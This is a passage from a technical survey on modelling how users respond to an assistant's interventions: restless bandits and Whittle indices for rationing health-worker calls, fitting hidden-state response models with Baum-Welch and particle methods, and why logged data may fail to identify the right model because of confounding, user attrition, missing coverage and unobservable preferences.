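The planner also needs the rates at which effects fade and return. Mintz and colleagues assume in their theory that the planner has these rates. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) treats them as unknown, in a similar model where each repetition reduces the effect by less than the one before. Repetition also does not always wear people out, judging by most of the new clinical reminders that Ancker and colleagues followed. Spacing those out would have delayed useful reminders for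 no clear benefit.

### Share scarce interventions among many users

A call or visit from a health worker costs more than an automated message, which is almost free. A programme that has thousands of users but can make only a few dozen calls a week has to decide whom to call as well as when.

Researchers model this as a *restless bandit*. Each user is a separate Markov decision process with two actions, call or do not call. Users are "restless" because their states can change whether or not anyone calls them. In each period, the programme can call at most K of its N users, and it aims to maximise total reward over time. *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as difficult as the POMDP problems described earlier. With 100 users and 10 calls, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose whom to call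 in a single week.

In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that replaces the limit on calls with a penalty for each call. Users then no longer compete for places, so the planner can solve the problem for each one separately. The *Whittle index* of a user in a given state is the smallest penalty at which calling and not calling are equally good. The programme computes this index for everyone and calls the K users with the highest values. The penalty plays the same role as β in the advice problem, except that it rations the programme's calls among users rather than one user's patience over time.

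In an invented example, two users are still engaged with a health programme. Each week of engagement is worth 1, a user who drops out never comes back, and the discount factor is 0.95.

| User | Stays another week without a call | Stays with a call | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 0.06 |
| B | 70% | 90% | 0.57 |

To derive the index, let p₀ and p₁ be the chances of staying without and with a call, and let V be the value of an engaged user. At the charge m where the two actions are equally good, V equals both 1 + γp₀V and 1 − m + γp₁V. Setting these equal gives

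$$m=\gamma\,(p_1-p_0)\,V=\frac{\gamma\,(p_1-p_0)}{1-\gamma p_0}$$

The call raises B's chance of staying by 20 percentage points and A's by only 5, and B will probably stay longer afterwards, so the index for B is almost ten times as high. A programme that calls the people at highest risk would call A instead, because A is far more likely to drop out.

The second of these reasons can outweigh the first. Suppose a third user has a 50% chance of staying without a call and a 75% chance with one. The call raises that chance by 25 points, more than it does for B, but the index is only 0.45 because this user will probably leave soon anyway. The index measures how much the call improves the user's whole future, not just how much it changes their behaviour this week.

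*Learn to Intervene* (Biswas, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) applies this to an Indian programme that sends automated health calls to about 2.3 million pregnant women, many of whom stop answering after a few months. The model has three states. "Self-motivated" women listen without help, "persuadable" women may listen more after a visit from a health worker, and "lost cause" women are unlikely to listen either way. The visits should therefore go mostly to persuadable women. Biswas and colleagues contrast this with earlier systems that targeted the patients predicted to be most likely to drop out. Field trials have since tested this approach.

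The index makes sense only if raising the charge never makes calling the best choice in a state where silence was best, a property known as *indexability*. Even then, calling the users with the highest indices is only approximately optimal, although the approximation becomes very good when there are many users. The planner must also know how each person would respond with and without a call. Wang and colleagues handle unknown probabilities by planning with the most favourable values consistent with the data, which leads the programme to call users it has little data on. Biswas and colleagues instead estimate the benefit of a visit directly from experience, and recommend only three states for programmes of a year or two because a more detailed model would learn too slowly.

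The rule maximises total engagement, so it can pass over the people in the worst position week after week if calls do little for them. If the organisers feel a duty to those people, the programme needs a different reward or a guaranteed minimum number of calls.

### Which feature of the user leads to which rule

Suppose a user has ignored three reminders in a row. What the assistant should do next depends on why.

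| What the user is like | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Adherence is steady, but each interruption is a nuisance | Save reminders for moments when they make a large difference |
| Follows some steps but falls back on bad habits at others | Recommend a plan that still works if the user skips steps |
| Doubts the assistant, but gains trust when it succeeds | Offer something useful with little at stake |
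| Tires of repetition and recovers with rest | Wait a few days, or change the kind of message |
| One of many, and responds to a call less than others do | Call someone else |

The three ignored reminders are compatible with every row of the table.

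## How are human response models fitted to data?

Researchers fit a response model by choosing its probabilities to make the recorded behaviour likely. This is simple when the record includes the user's state, and much harder when it includes only the assistant's actions and the user's replies. A record of three hundred reminders and replies, rather than three, makes some models of a user much less plausible than others.

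### When the user's state is visible

Suppose the office assistant asks its users after every step whether they were paying attention. Researchers can then estimate response probabilities by counting. If attentive users received 50 prompts and were still attentive at the next step in 40 cases, the estimated probability is 0.8, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.11. With only 5 prompts and 4 such cases, the estimate is the same but the margin is about 0.35.

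Counting needs too much data when a model has many states. A model with 625 states has 390,000 free transition probabilities for each action, and most of those transitions will never occur in the record. Regression needs far less data because it assumes that the probability changes smoothly with a few features, such as the number of recent prompts. Mayer and Steyvers could fit their switch-off model this way because anyone can see whether an assistant is on. But a smooth curve will miss a sudden change, such as a user losing patience at exactly the third prompt.

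An assistant can also keep counting the user's responses while it works. It might start with one imaginary case of each outcome, so that an outcome seen in four of five cases has an estimated probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.71. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a *Bayes-adaptive POMDP*, which makes such counts part of the state. If the user's attention is hidden, the assistant doesn't know which count to increase, so its belief has to cover both the counts and the user's state. Its plans then account for what it would learn from each intervention, but the number of possible counts grows with every step.

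### The likelihood when the state is hidden

Most records contain only interventions and responses. For these records, researchers judge a set of parameters by its *likelihood*, the probability of the recorded responses under a model with those parameters.

In the office example, suppose the assistant prompts twice, and the user ignores the first prompt and accepts the second. The user's attention could have taken four paths. With the probabilities used earlier (a starting belief of 0.6, acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.2, and chances of 0.8 and 0.3 of being attentive next), they compare as follows:

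| Attention at the two prompts | Probability of this path and both replies | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, attentive | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.043 | 24% |
| Attentive, inattentive | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002 | 1% |
| Inattentive, attentive | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.086 | 49% |
| Inattentive, inattentive | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.045 | 25% |

The likelihood is the sum, 0.177. It would be 0.222 if inattentive users recovered with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3, so this short record is weak evidence for faster recovery.

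A hundred prompts would make about 10^30 paths, but the belief update avoids listing them. Its denominator is the probability of the latest response given everything before it, so the likelihood is the product of those denominators:

$$L(\lambda)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(o_t\mid b_t,a_t)$$

Here λ stands for all the unknown parameters, and b_t is the belief just before response t. In the example, the product is 0.38 × 0.465 = 0.177, as before.

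### Expectation-maximisation

*Expectation-maximisation* finds parameters with a high likelihood by alternating between two steps. The version for chains of hidden states is the *Baum-Welch algorithm*.

The first step uses the current parameters and the whole record, including later replies, to calculate how likely each hidden state and transition was. Just after the ignored prompt, the belief that the user had been attentive was 0.16. It rises to 0.26 once the calculation includes the user's acceptance of the next prompt.

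The second step treats these probabilities as fractional counts. The table has 0.49 transitions from inattentive to attentive and 0.25 from inattentive to inattentive, so the new estimate of the recovery probability is 0.49/0.74 = 0.66. The algorithm re-estimates the other parameters in the same way, then returns to the first step. The likelihood never falls between rounds, and the algorithm stops when the likelihood no longer rises noticeably.

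With too little data, this produces models that are far too confident. The best fit to the two replies is a user who always starts inattentive, ignores the first prompt, recovers and accepts the second. Under that model the record has a probability of 1, but the model is useless for predicting how anyone else will respond.

Estimates of exactly 0 or 1 also appear in published models. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, fitted a two-state trust model to 16 people who each made 60 simulated hospital deliveries. Participants could send a robot or steer it themselves. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial. In the fitted model, low trust recovers with probability 0.10 after a long explanation, 0.04 after an apology and 0 after a short explanation or a denial.

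These differences are estimated from very few events. The robot failed a quarter of the time, so even if participants had sent it on all 960 deliveries, they would have seen about 240 failures. If all four messages were equally common, each would have followed about 60 failures, and a recovery rate of 0.10 would correspond to at most six recoveries. The data hardly justify concluding that long explanations repair trust best, and a planner that used the estimated rates of zero would never give a distrustful user a short explanation.

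Expectation-maximisation can also stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so researchers usually run it from several starting points. It does not label the states it finds. Mangalindan and colleagues checked theirs against participants' trust ratings and found that the median estimated probability of high trust rose with the rating.

*Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) used several safeguards against small samples. Participants learned to steer a cursor with 20 finger joints, and a device could vibrate one finger as a hint. The researchers fitted a model with seven hidden levels of skill to 480 movements by each of five people. A full table covering six pairs of targets and six hint options (five fingers or none) would have 1,512 free transition probabilities.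 Logistic regression needs fewer than 500 coefficients, even with separate coefficients for every target pair and finger.

They also penalised large coefficients, repeated the fit with the participants in different orders, and chose the number of skill levels by how well the model predicted data held back from fitting. In a test with 30 people in three groups, those who received hints from the resulting POMDP policy ended their movements closer to the target than those who received hints from a simpler rule or no hints. That difference was significant only at the 10% level, and most of the other differences were not significant even at that level.

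### Particle marginal Metropolis-Hastings

Baum-Welch gives a single best set of parameters and does not show how many others would fit almost as well. *Particle marginal Metropolis-Hastings* (PMMH) instead produces a large sample of plausible parameter sets. It also works when the hidden state is continuous, so a modeller does not have to divide engagement into 20 levels the way Steyvers and Mayer did for planning.

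PMMH estimates the likelihood with a *particle filter*, which tracks a set of simulated users. In the office example, the filter might start with 1,000 simulated users, about 600 of them attentive. When the real user ignores a prompt, the filter weights each simulated user by their chance of ignoring it, which is 0.1 if they are attentive and 0.8 if not. The average weight is about 0.38, which estimates the denominator of the belief update. The filter then draws a new set of users in proportion to the weights, moves each one to the next step using the transition function, and repeats the process. The product of the average weights from all the steps estimates the likelihood.

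The rest of the algorithm is a random walk through possible parameters:

1. Propose new parameters near the current ones.
2. Run the particle filter with the proposed parameters to estimate their likelihood.
3. Multiply that likelihood by the prior probability of the parameters, and compare the result with the same product for the current ones.
4. Move if the proposal scores higher. If it scores lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two scores, and otherwise stay. (If some moves are easier to propose than their reverse, the ratio needs a correction.)
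5. Record the current parameters and return to the first step.

In the two-prompt example with equal priors, the walk would always accept a move from a recovery probability of 0.3 to one of 0.5, and would accept the reverse move 80% of the time. Over many rounds, it visits each region in proportion to how plausible that region is.

The filter's estimates are noisy, but they are right on average however few simulated users it has. Dahlin and Schön (2015) explain in *Getting Started with Particle Metropolis-Hastings for Inference in Nonlinear Dynamical Models* that this property is essential because it lets the walk sample from the correct distribution despite the noise. Using very few simulated users still causes trouble in practice, because one chance overestimate can keep the walk in the same place for a long time.

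### Pooling data across users

Few people produce enough data to fit a separate model to each person. If users behave independently, researchers can multiply their likelihoods together and use any of these methods to fit one model to everyone's records. This is called *complete pooling*, and the resulting model can fail to describe any individual user. For example, if half of users follow 90% of advice and the other half follow 30%, the pooled adherence is 60%, which is wrong for both groups.

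A *hierarchical model* assumes that each user's parameters come from a distribution across the population, and it estimates both the parameters and the distribution. Each user's estimate is a compromise between the population average and that user's own data. Suppose average adherence is 0.6 and the model gives this average the same weight as ten observed replies. A new user who follows one of the first five pieces of advice gets an estimate of (6 + 1)/(10 + 5) = 0.47. Once the user has followed 10 out of 50, the estimate is 0.27, close to the user's own rate of 0.2.

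### Learning about one user during the interaction

PMMH runs through the whole record for every proposal, which is too slow for an assistant that must update its model after every action. *Nested particle filtering* instead uses two layers of guesses. The outer layer holds candidate values of the user's fixed parameters. For each candidate, the inner layer holds a set of simulated users with those parameters but different hidden states. When the real user acts, the filter moves every simulated user forward one step and calculates the probability that each would take that action. It then multiplies each candidate's weight by the average probability across its simulated users, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

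Suppose two possible rates of forgetting, one low and one high, start with equal weight, and the user then rechecks something. If people with the low rate would do this 10% of the time and people with the high rate 40% of the time, the weights become 0.2 for the low rate and 0.8 for the high rate.

Crisan and Míguez (2013) designed the method in *Nested particle filters for online parameter estimation in discrete-time state-space Markov models* so that each update takes the same amount of computation however long the data record is. They prove that quadrupling both the number of candidate parameter values and the number of simulated states (particles) for each candidate halves the bound on the error.

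Zhu and colleagues used nested filtering on the forgetful maze-walkers described earlier. The simulated user's beliefs depend on everything they still remember, so each update takes longer as the record grows, though it is still much faster than an exact calculation. The researchers preferred nested filtering to PMMH because a user's behaviour depends on their forgetting rate, and computing the behaviour for a new rate is slow. They computed it in advance for 11 rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

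The filter observed the users without helping them. Its average error in estimating the forgetting rate fell 90% from its first-step level within 45 steps and 95% within 78. After 100 steps the error was 0.0087. In one example with a true rate of 0.4, the estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because users with those rates often act alike. When users' decisions were noisier, the filter learned more slowly and was left with a larger error.

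These figures show how fast the method learns when only the user's forgetting rate is unknown. The assistant was given the maze, correct models of how users forget and how they choose actions based on what they remember, and 11 candidate rates that always included the true one. A real person might forget some rooms faster than others, or remember perfectly but enjoy exploring. The filter would still converge on whichever candidate rate best predicted that person's actions.

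### A fitted model of trust and workload

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) fitted a POMDP to data from human participants and then used it to control an assistant. Participants searched simulated buildings in light or heavy armour, on the advice of a robot that was right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. At what the researchers call low transparency, the robot gave only its advice. At medium transparency it added a danger reading, and at high transparency it also added thermal images.

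The researchers recruited 221 people online and kept the data of 196, each of whom searched 15 buildings at each level of transparency, giving 8,820 decisions in total. The hidden state consists of trust and workload, each either low or high. The researchers assumed that trust affects only whether people follow the advice and that workload affects only how long they take to decide. This let them model trust and workload separately, with a total of 48 free transition probabilities, compared with 144 for a joint model. They fitted the trust model with the Baum-Welch algorithm. Baum-Welch does not easily handle the distribution of response times, so they fitted the workload model with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions.

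In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the advice 98% of the time and people with low trust reject it 99.7% of the time. Seeing a person follow the advice once therefore raises the estimated probability of high trust from 0.5 to 0.997, so the hidden state is little more than a record of the person's last decision.

It may not reflect trust, either. When the robot reports no gunmen, it is wrong 30% of the time, so following its advice to wear light armour takes 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 in heavy armour. A sensible participant given only the advice would therefore always wear heavy armour. The model would count this as high trust whenever the robot recommended heavy armour and low trust whenever it recommended light armour.

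The study of hospital deliveries and the one by Akash and colleagues use "low trust" to describe different behaviour. In the hospital study, participants with low trust still sent the robot about half the time. The starting probability of low trust is 0.94 in the hospital model and 0.13 in the model by Akash and colleagues. Each paper offers an explanation for its figure, but the figures measure different things, so a designer cannot apply one assistant's figure to another.

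Akash and colleagues computed three policies for choosing the level of transparency, which gave different weights to good decisions and fast responses. They tested these on two new groups, of 100 and 97 people. People made better decisions but responded more slowly when transparency was always high than when it was always low. All three adaptive policies fell between the two on both measures.

A designer can therefore choose a compromise by changing the weights. But tracking trust and workload may not have helped, because switching between levels at random would also give results between the extremes. A comparison with a random policy that used each level equally often would show whether it did. The researchers also point out that they fitted the model to people who saw one level for a whole mission, whereas their policies sometimes changed the level rapidly.

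### A theory-based model against a fitted one

Van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel, in *Balancing the Mental Load*, compared a POMDP built from psychological theory with one fitted to data. Participants had to remember which wires an agent told them to cut in a simulated bomb. In each of 12 trials, the agent chose how many wires to give, from 3 to 10. Forty people worked with each POMDP, and another forty with a simple adaptive rule that added a wire after every correct answer and removed one after two failures in a row.

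The theory-based model treats the person's memory capacity as hidden. In this model, capacity tends to rise over the first five trials as the task becomes familiar, fall at the sixth because of stress, and fall again from the ninth because of fatigue. To produce the fitted model, the researchers used PMMH to adjust the probabilities of these changes to data from the 80 people in the other two conditions. The fitted model therefore described earlier participants as a group rather than each new user.

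Both POMDP agents led to significantly more correct answers than the simple rule, with no significant difference in the average number of wires. The two did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy. The paper's regression coefficients imply roughly these rates of correct answers:

| Agent | First trial | Last trial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 75% | 34% | 55% |
| Theory-based POMDP | 41% | 83% | 64% |
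| Fitted POMDP | 57% | 70% | 63% |

The simple rule was a weak baseline on this measure. It keeps adding wires until additions and removals balance, which happens when people are right only about 30% to 40% of the time, depending on how the rule counts a third failure in a row. The POMDP agents' reward penalised exceeding the person's capacity. A simple rule designed for a higher success rate might have done as well.

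Van Sinttruije and colleagues suggest that the theory-based model may already have been broad enough to suit different people, or that the fitted model may have matched earlier participants too closely. Two features of the design may also explain the result. The priors were centred on the theory-based model and discouraged large departures from it, so the two agents were bound to be similar. The theory-based model also included the experiment's timetable of stress, which an assistant in an office would not have. With 40 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from fitting.

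### Hand-built and learned models

A flexible learned model, such as a neural network that predicts the user's next action, needs no psychological theory but does need more data. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared a learned model with a hand-built one in a driving simulator. A robot car had to merge in front of a simulated driver, who would make room if the car moved over. In the hand-built model, the driver balances five concerns, such as making progress and avoiding collisions, with a learned weight for each. The learned model was a neural network with more than 30,000 weights.

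The robot with the hand-built model could merge before it had observed any interaction between the two cars, because the model assumed that drivers avoid collisions. The network needed about ten times as much data to do as well, and did so only when the researchers included examples of successful merges. When the robot with the network had to gather its own data, the network initially predicted that the driver would not make room, so the robot never tried to merge and never collected the data that would have corrected the prediction.

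The hand-built model also did well when the researchers changed the driver to violate its assumptions, for example by adding blind spots or making the driver aggressive. This was partly luck, because the model wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would slow down, which led a short-sighted planner to make a merge that proved useful later. Swamy and colleagues expect that with enough suitable data, learned models would usually outperform hand-built ones.

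Hand-built models and small fitted models are easier to inspect than neural networks. Kamboj and colleagues could see from their model's transition probabilities that vibrating the thumb helped with vertical movements, which matched what they had observed in the experiment. But a readable label can mislead, as "trust" does in the model by Akash and colleagues. A neural network has no such labels, but its mistakes are harder to find before it is used with people.

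A designer with little data can start from theory and use the data to correct it, just as a new user's replies correct the population average. More data will correct a wrong parameter value, but if the theory leaves out annoyance, the fitted model will attribute annoyance's effects to something else.

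## Why can the same data support rival response models?

A fitted response model can predict every recorded reply correctly and still be wrong about what would happen if the assistant behaved differently. More data will correct the error only if the quantity being estimated is *identifiable*, meaning that enough data of the same kind would determine it uniquely. Identifiability depends on what the researchers already know. Zhu and colleagues already knew how their simulated users worked, so they only had to estimate a forgetting rate. Researchers who study real people rarely know that much, and their records often come from an assistant that wasn't designed to collect evidence.

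### An assistant that never stays silent

Suppose an assistant gives advice at every step, and adherence falls by 30% each time, from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. One explanation is that redundant advice tires users, as in the model by Steyvers and Mayer. Another is that users' interest in the assistant falls by 30% a step regardless of what it does. Both models fit the data perfectly, and data from ten thousand more users who also received advice at every step would not distinguish them.

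The two models make different predictions for steps without advice, which never occur in the data. If a new user receives no advice for five steps, the first model predicts an adherence of 1.0 and the second predicts 0.7⁵ = 0.17. In one possible sequence of tasks, following advice adds 0.05 to the reward on each of five minor tasks, then 1 on an important task.

| Plan | Expected gain if advice wears users out | Expected gain if interest fades with time |
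|---|---|---|
| Advise on all six tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Advise only on the last | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The best policy is therefore to stay silent until the important task under the first model, and to speak from the start under the second. The models' predictions match in the first row because that row's policy produced the data. Many mixtures of the two explanations fit the data equally well. For example, users might keep 90% of their adherence as each step passes and 78% of the remainder after each piece of advice.

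The record lacks *coverage*, since it has no examples of an action that the planner is considering. In *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can have almost the same likelihood as the true one without having the right parameters. They prove a limit on the parameter error, but only for data in which every action has some minimum probability after every observation. One step in their proof bounds the error in predicting pairs of observations, and the main term of that bound is inversely proportional to the minimum probability. If the assistant is silent 1% of the time, the bound is about 50 times looser than if it is silent half the time.

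Rules that switch between prompting and silence can leave the same gap in the data. An assistant that prompts whenever its belief exceeds 0.43 produces no data on silence above that threshold or on prompts below it, so any prediction about those cases comes from the model's assumed shape.

### Help that goes where it is needed

Even when a record includes both tasks where the assistant helped and tasks where it stayed silent, comparing the two can mislead. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, help always raises the chance of success by 0.1, and the assistant mostly helps with the hard tasks.

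| Task | Share that gets help | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Easy | 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Among tasks with help, the success rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. Among tasks without help, it is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. Help raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, but in this comparison it appears to lower it by 38. A planner that used these rates would never offer help.

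This is *confounding*, because difficulty affects both who gets help and who succeeds. If the log records difficulty, researchers can compare tasks of equal difficulty and will find the true gain of 0.1. If it doesn't, the comparison is biased however long the log is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes two probabilities. The first is the chance of a next state among the cases where the assistant happened to act, which is 0.36 here. The second is the chance of that state if someone made the assistant act in every case, which is 0.60, compared with 0.50 if it never acted. Planning requires the second kind in the transition function.

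Well-timed help does not cause confounding by itself. If the log contains everything the assistant used to decide, its decision rule contributes the same factor to the likelihood of every candidate model, as Zhang and colleagues note, so it cannot favour one over another. Confounding can arise when a decision depends on something outside the log, such as when a user asks for help because they are stuck and the log does not record that they are stuck.

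*Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) analysed in three ways the help that a program gave children as it listened to them read aloud. Two of the analyses found that help hurt. The third, which also estimated what each child knew, found that help improved both the current attempt and long-term learning. Beck and colleagues consider the third the strongest. Children might get more help with words they don't know, which could make help look harmful if an analysis ignores what they know. But the third result depends on a model of hidden knowledge, which has its own problems.

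Researchers can also test how strong the confounding would have to be to change the conclusion, an approach that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls sensitivity analysis. The data cannot determine the right limit on the confounding, so researchers try different ones. In the example above, if the unaided success rate on tasks with help could be up to 0.3 lower than on the others, the effect of help on those tasks lies between −0.38 and −0.08, so help still looks harmful. If the difference could be up to 0.5, the range becomes −0.38 to +0.12, which includes the true effect but does not show whether help is good or bad.

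A *proxy variable*, a measurement related to the hidden factor, can sometimes reduce the bias. For example, the time a user has already spent on a task might be a proxy for its difficulty. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Sequential Persuasion Process with Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses proxies in a POMDP where an unrecorded factor affects how messages change a person's beliefs.

### What the user would have done alone

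In Steyvers and Mayer's model, whether advice raises or lowers engagement depends on what the user would have decided without the advice, and the log does not contain that decision.

A calculation from their equations shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose two users receive advice on every task. Alone, A would be right 30% of the time and B 70%. A needs the advice more often, so A's engagement settles at around 0.7 and B's at around 0.3. Each user makes an error when they would have been wrong alone and also ignore the advice. This happens 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time for A and 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% for B. Both are therefore right 79% of the time, although advice adds 49 percentage points to A's accuracy and only 9 to B's.

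The order of errors differs slightly between A and B. At the default learning rate of 0.3, two consecutive decisions are both wrong 4.4% of the time under A and 3.3% under B, a difference that would take more than a thousand decisions from one user to detect. If the learning rate is also unknown, even this difference can disappear, because under B with a rate of 0.015, two consecutive decisions are also both wrong 4.4% of the time. Only patterns across more than two decisions could then distinguish the models.

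A few dozen steps without advice would show whether a user is more like A or B, but not which pieces of advice were redundant. A researcher testing whether it is redundant advice that tires people still could not separate the redundant advice from the necessary advice, except where the user made an error and so clearly needed help.

Logs that omit the user's action cause a related problem. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that, in general, researchers cannot use data from one person to separate the probabilities of unseen actions from their effects. Data from several people can help if those people choose differently but their actions have the same effects. However, a planner may not always need to separate the two. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, researchers can identify the value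 of a new policy from the states that follow, even when the true actions are hidden.

### Users who leave

Suppose an intervention annoys 20 out of 100 users, and half of those 20 leave before the next step. Only 90 users have records at the next step, and 10 of them are annoyed, so the estimated risk of annoyance is 11% instead of 20%. If all 20 left, the estimate would be zero. Stronger reactions to an assistant therefore leave less evidence of annoyance in its data, and a planner that relies on these estimates will interrupt too often.

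Recording departures helps, but people also leave because they finish a project or change jobs. If the log shows ten departures without reasons, the risk of annoyance could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. Kuo and colleagues' study of professional developers, which lost more than half of its active users, has this problem.

The guarantee by Zhang and colleagues for a single long record assumes that the user keeps returning to every hidden state. Permanent departures also break this assumption, because a user who has left for good stays in one state. Researchers then have to learn from many short records, and the most easily annoyed users contribute the shortest ones.

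### Differences between users that look like change

Suppose half of users follow 90% of advice and the other half follow 30%, and these rates never change. In the pooled data, users who have just ignored a piece of advice ignore the next one 63% of the time, while those who have just followed one ignore the next 25% of the time. This difference arises because someone who ignores advice probably belongs to the second group, but it could be mistaken for evidence that ignoring advice makes people less receptive.

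The assistant's best action depends on which explanation is right. If users' responsiveness changes over time, the assistant might get someone who has just ignored it to respond again, perhaps by waiting. But waiting won't help if users only differ from one another in how responsive they are, and the assistant should expect little from this person next month too. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians mostly overrode repeats of a reminder they had already overridden, which fits either explanation.

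With two replies from each user, a model in which users change can match the pooled data exactly, even if users only differ from one another. A third reply distinguishes the two explanations. Among users who ignored the first piece of advice and followed the second, 25% will ignore the third if only the latest reply matters. If users differ but don't change, 52% will ignore it, because the first reply is still evidence about the person.

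*Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that, under suitable conditions, the joint distribution of three consecutive observations determines the whole hidden Markov model, apart from the names of its hidden states. But researchers lose that information if they keep only averages.

### A dispute about student models

Researchers have argued in detail about this question for *knowledge tracing*, a standard model in educational software. In this model, a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and may learn it with each practice. Students who know the skill sometimes slip, and those who don't sometimes guess correctly. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, presented three sets of parameters that predict the same average performance at every stage of practice. In the two sets shown below, a student learns with probability 10%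 per practice and slips 5% of the time.

| | Few guesses | Many guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Students who know the skill at the start | 56% | 1% |
| Correct answers from students who don't know it | 0% | 53% |
| Practice needed for mastery | 24 | 32 |
| Students right on both of their first two attempts | 51% | 31% |

(The practice figures are those of Beck and Chang. The parameters they print give 21 and 29, but the gap is eight either way.)

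The last row, calculated from the same parameters, shows that the models are not equivalent. They give the same average curve but different predictions for individual sequences of answers. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* explains that the average curves can match because they depend on only three quantities, while the model has four parameters. *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) uses an existing result on hidden Markov models to show that knowledge tracing is identifiable under mild conditions.

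Doroudi and Brunskill argue that the real problem is that the best-fitting parameters sometimes contradict the model's intended meaning, which can happen when students learn in a way the model does not allow for. Beck and Chang had found estimates of this kind in data from 360 children who used the reading program. Their baseline model implied that a child needs 5,306 encounters with the word "Rome" to master it. Adding prior beliefs about plausible learning rates reduced this to 16. Yet the two models predicted new children's performance almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.614 and 0.620, so predictive accuracy was no reason to trust either figure.

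### Hidden states that no record can separate

Swapping the names "engaged" and "annoyed" throughout a fitted model leaves the likelihood unchanged, though researchers can usually tell afterwards which state is which.

Splitting one state into two is a worse problem. Suppose that some users accept 90% of prompts because they are content, and others accept 90% because they are resigned. If the two groups also behave alike afterwards, a model with one state fits as well as a model with two. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) confirms that splitting a state in this way can leave the distribution of observations unchanged, however long the record is. An assistant that aims to keep users content needs to tell the two groups apart, but it can't do so from their replies.

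Trying more actions does not always reveal which model is correct. In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) construct two POMDPs that give the same distribution of observations under any sequence of actions, although their hidden states change in different ways. Their learning method therefore groups states that produce the same observations and estimates only the movement between groups.

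A fitted model can also include states that don't exist. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) reports simulations in which the assumed distribution of responses had the wrong shape, and the usual model selection criteria favoured models with extra states because they fit better. For instance, if a user's response times have a longer tail than the model allows, a researcher may mistake the slowest responses for evidence of a separate "distracted" state.

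### Users who react to the new policy

Suppose an assistant is silent on a random tenth of tasks. Users know that the silence means nothing, so they check their own work and get 50% of the hard tasks right. The data include silent tasks, and the silence was random, so there is no confounding. A designer uses the data to build an assistant that stays silent whenever it expects the user to succeed alone. Users notice the pattern, take silence as approval and stop checking. When the new assistant wrongly stays silent on hard tasks, they get 30% right.

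No record from the old assistant could have revealed this change. The same problem arises in forecasting the effects of government policy, where economists call it the Lucas critique. It also affects how far experimental results carry over to other settings. Participants in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment had reason to believe that the adviser's silence was meaningful, and people who know that it is random may respond differently.

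### Goals and mistakes

To serve its users, an assistant also needs to know what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants, even to an observer who knows exactly what that person would do in every situation.

A person can be modelled as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each state, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, because a planner can always output that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

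A user who dismisses every reminder to take a break may want breaks but lack self-control, or may not want breaks and be acting sensibly. Both explanations can predict the same response to every possible schedule of reminders, so no experiment with schedules will tell them apart. The difference matters because the assistant should look for a better kind of reminder in the first case and stop sending reminders in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function compatible with the user's behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

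When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, the person's only wish is to do exactly what they do. In a third, the person wants the opposite and always fails. Each program needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible.

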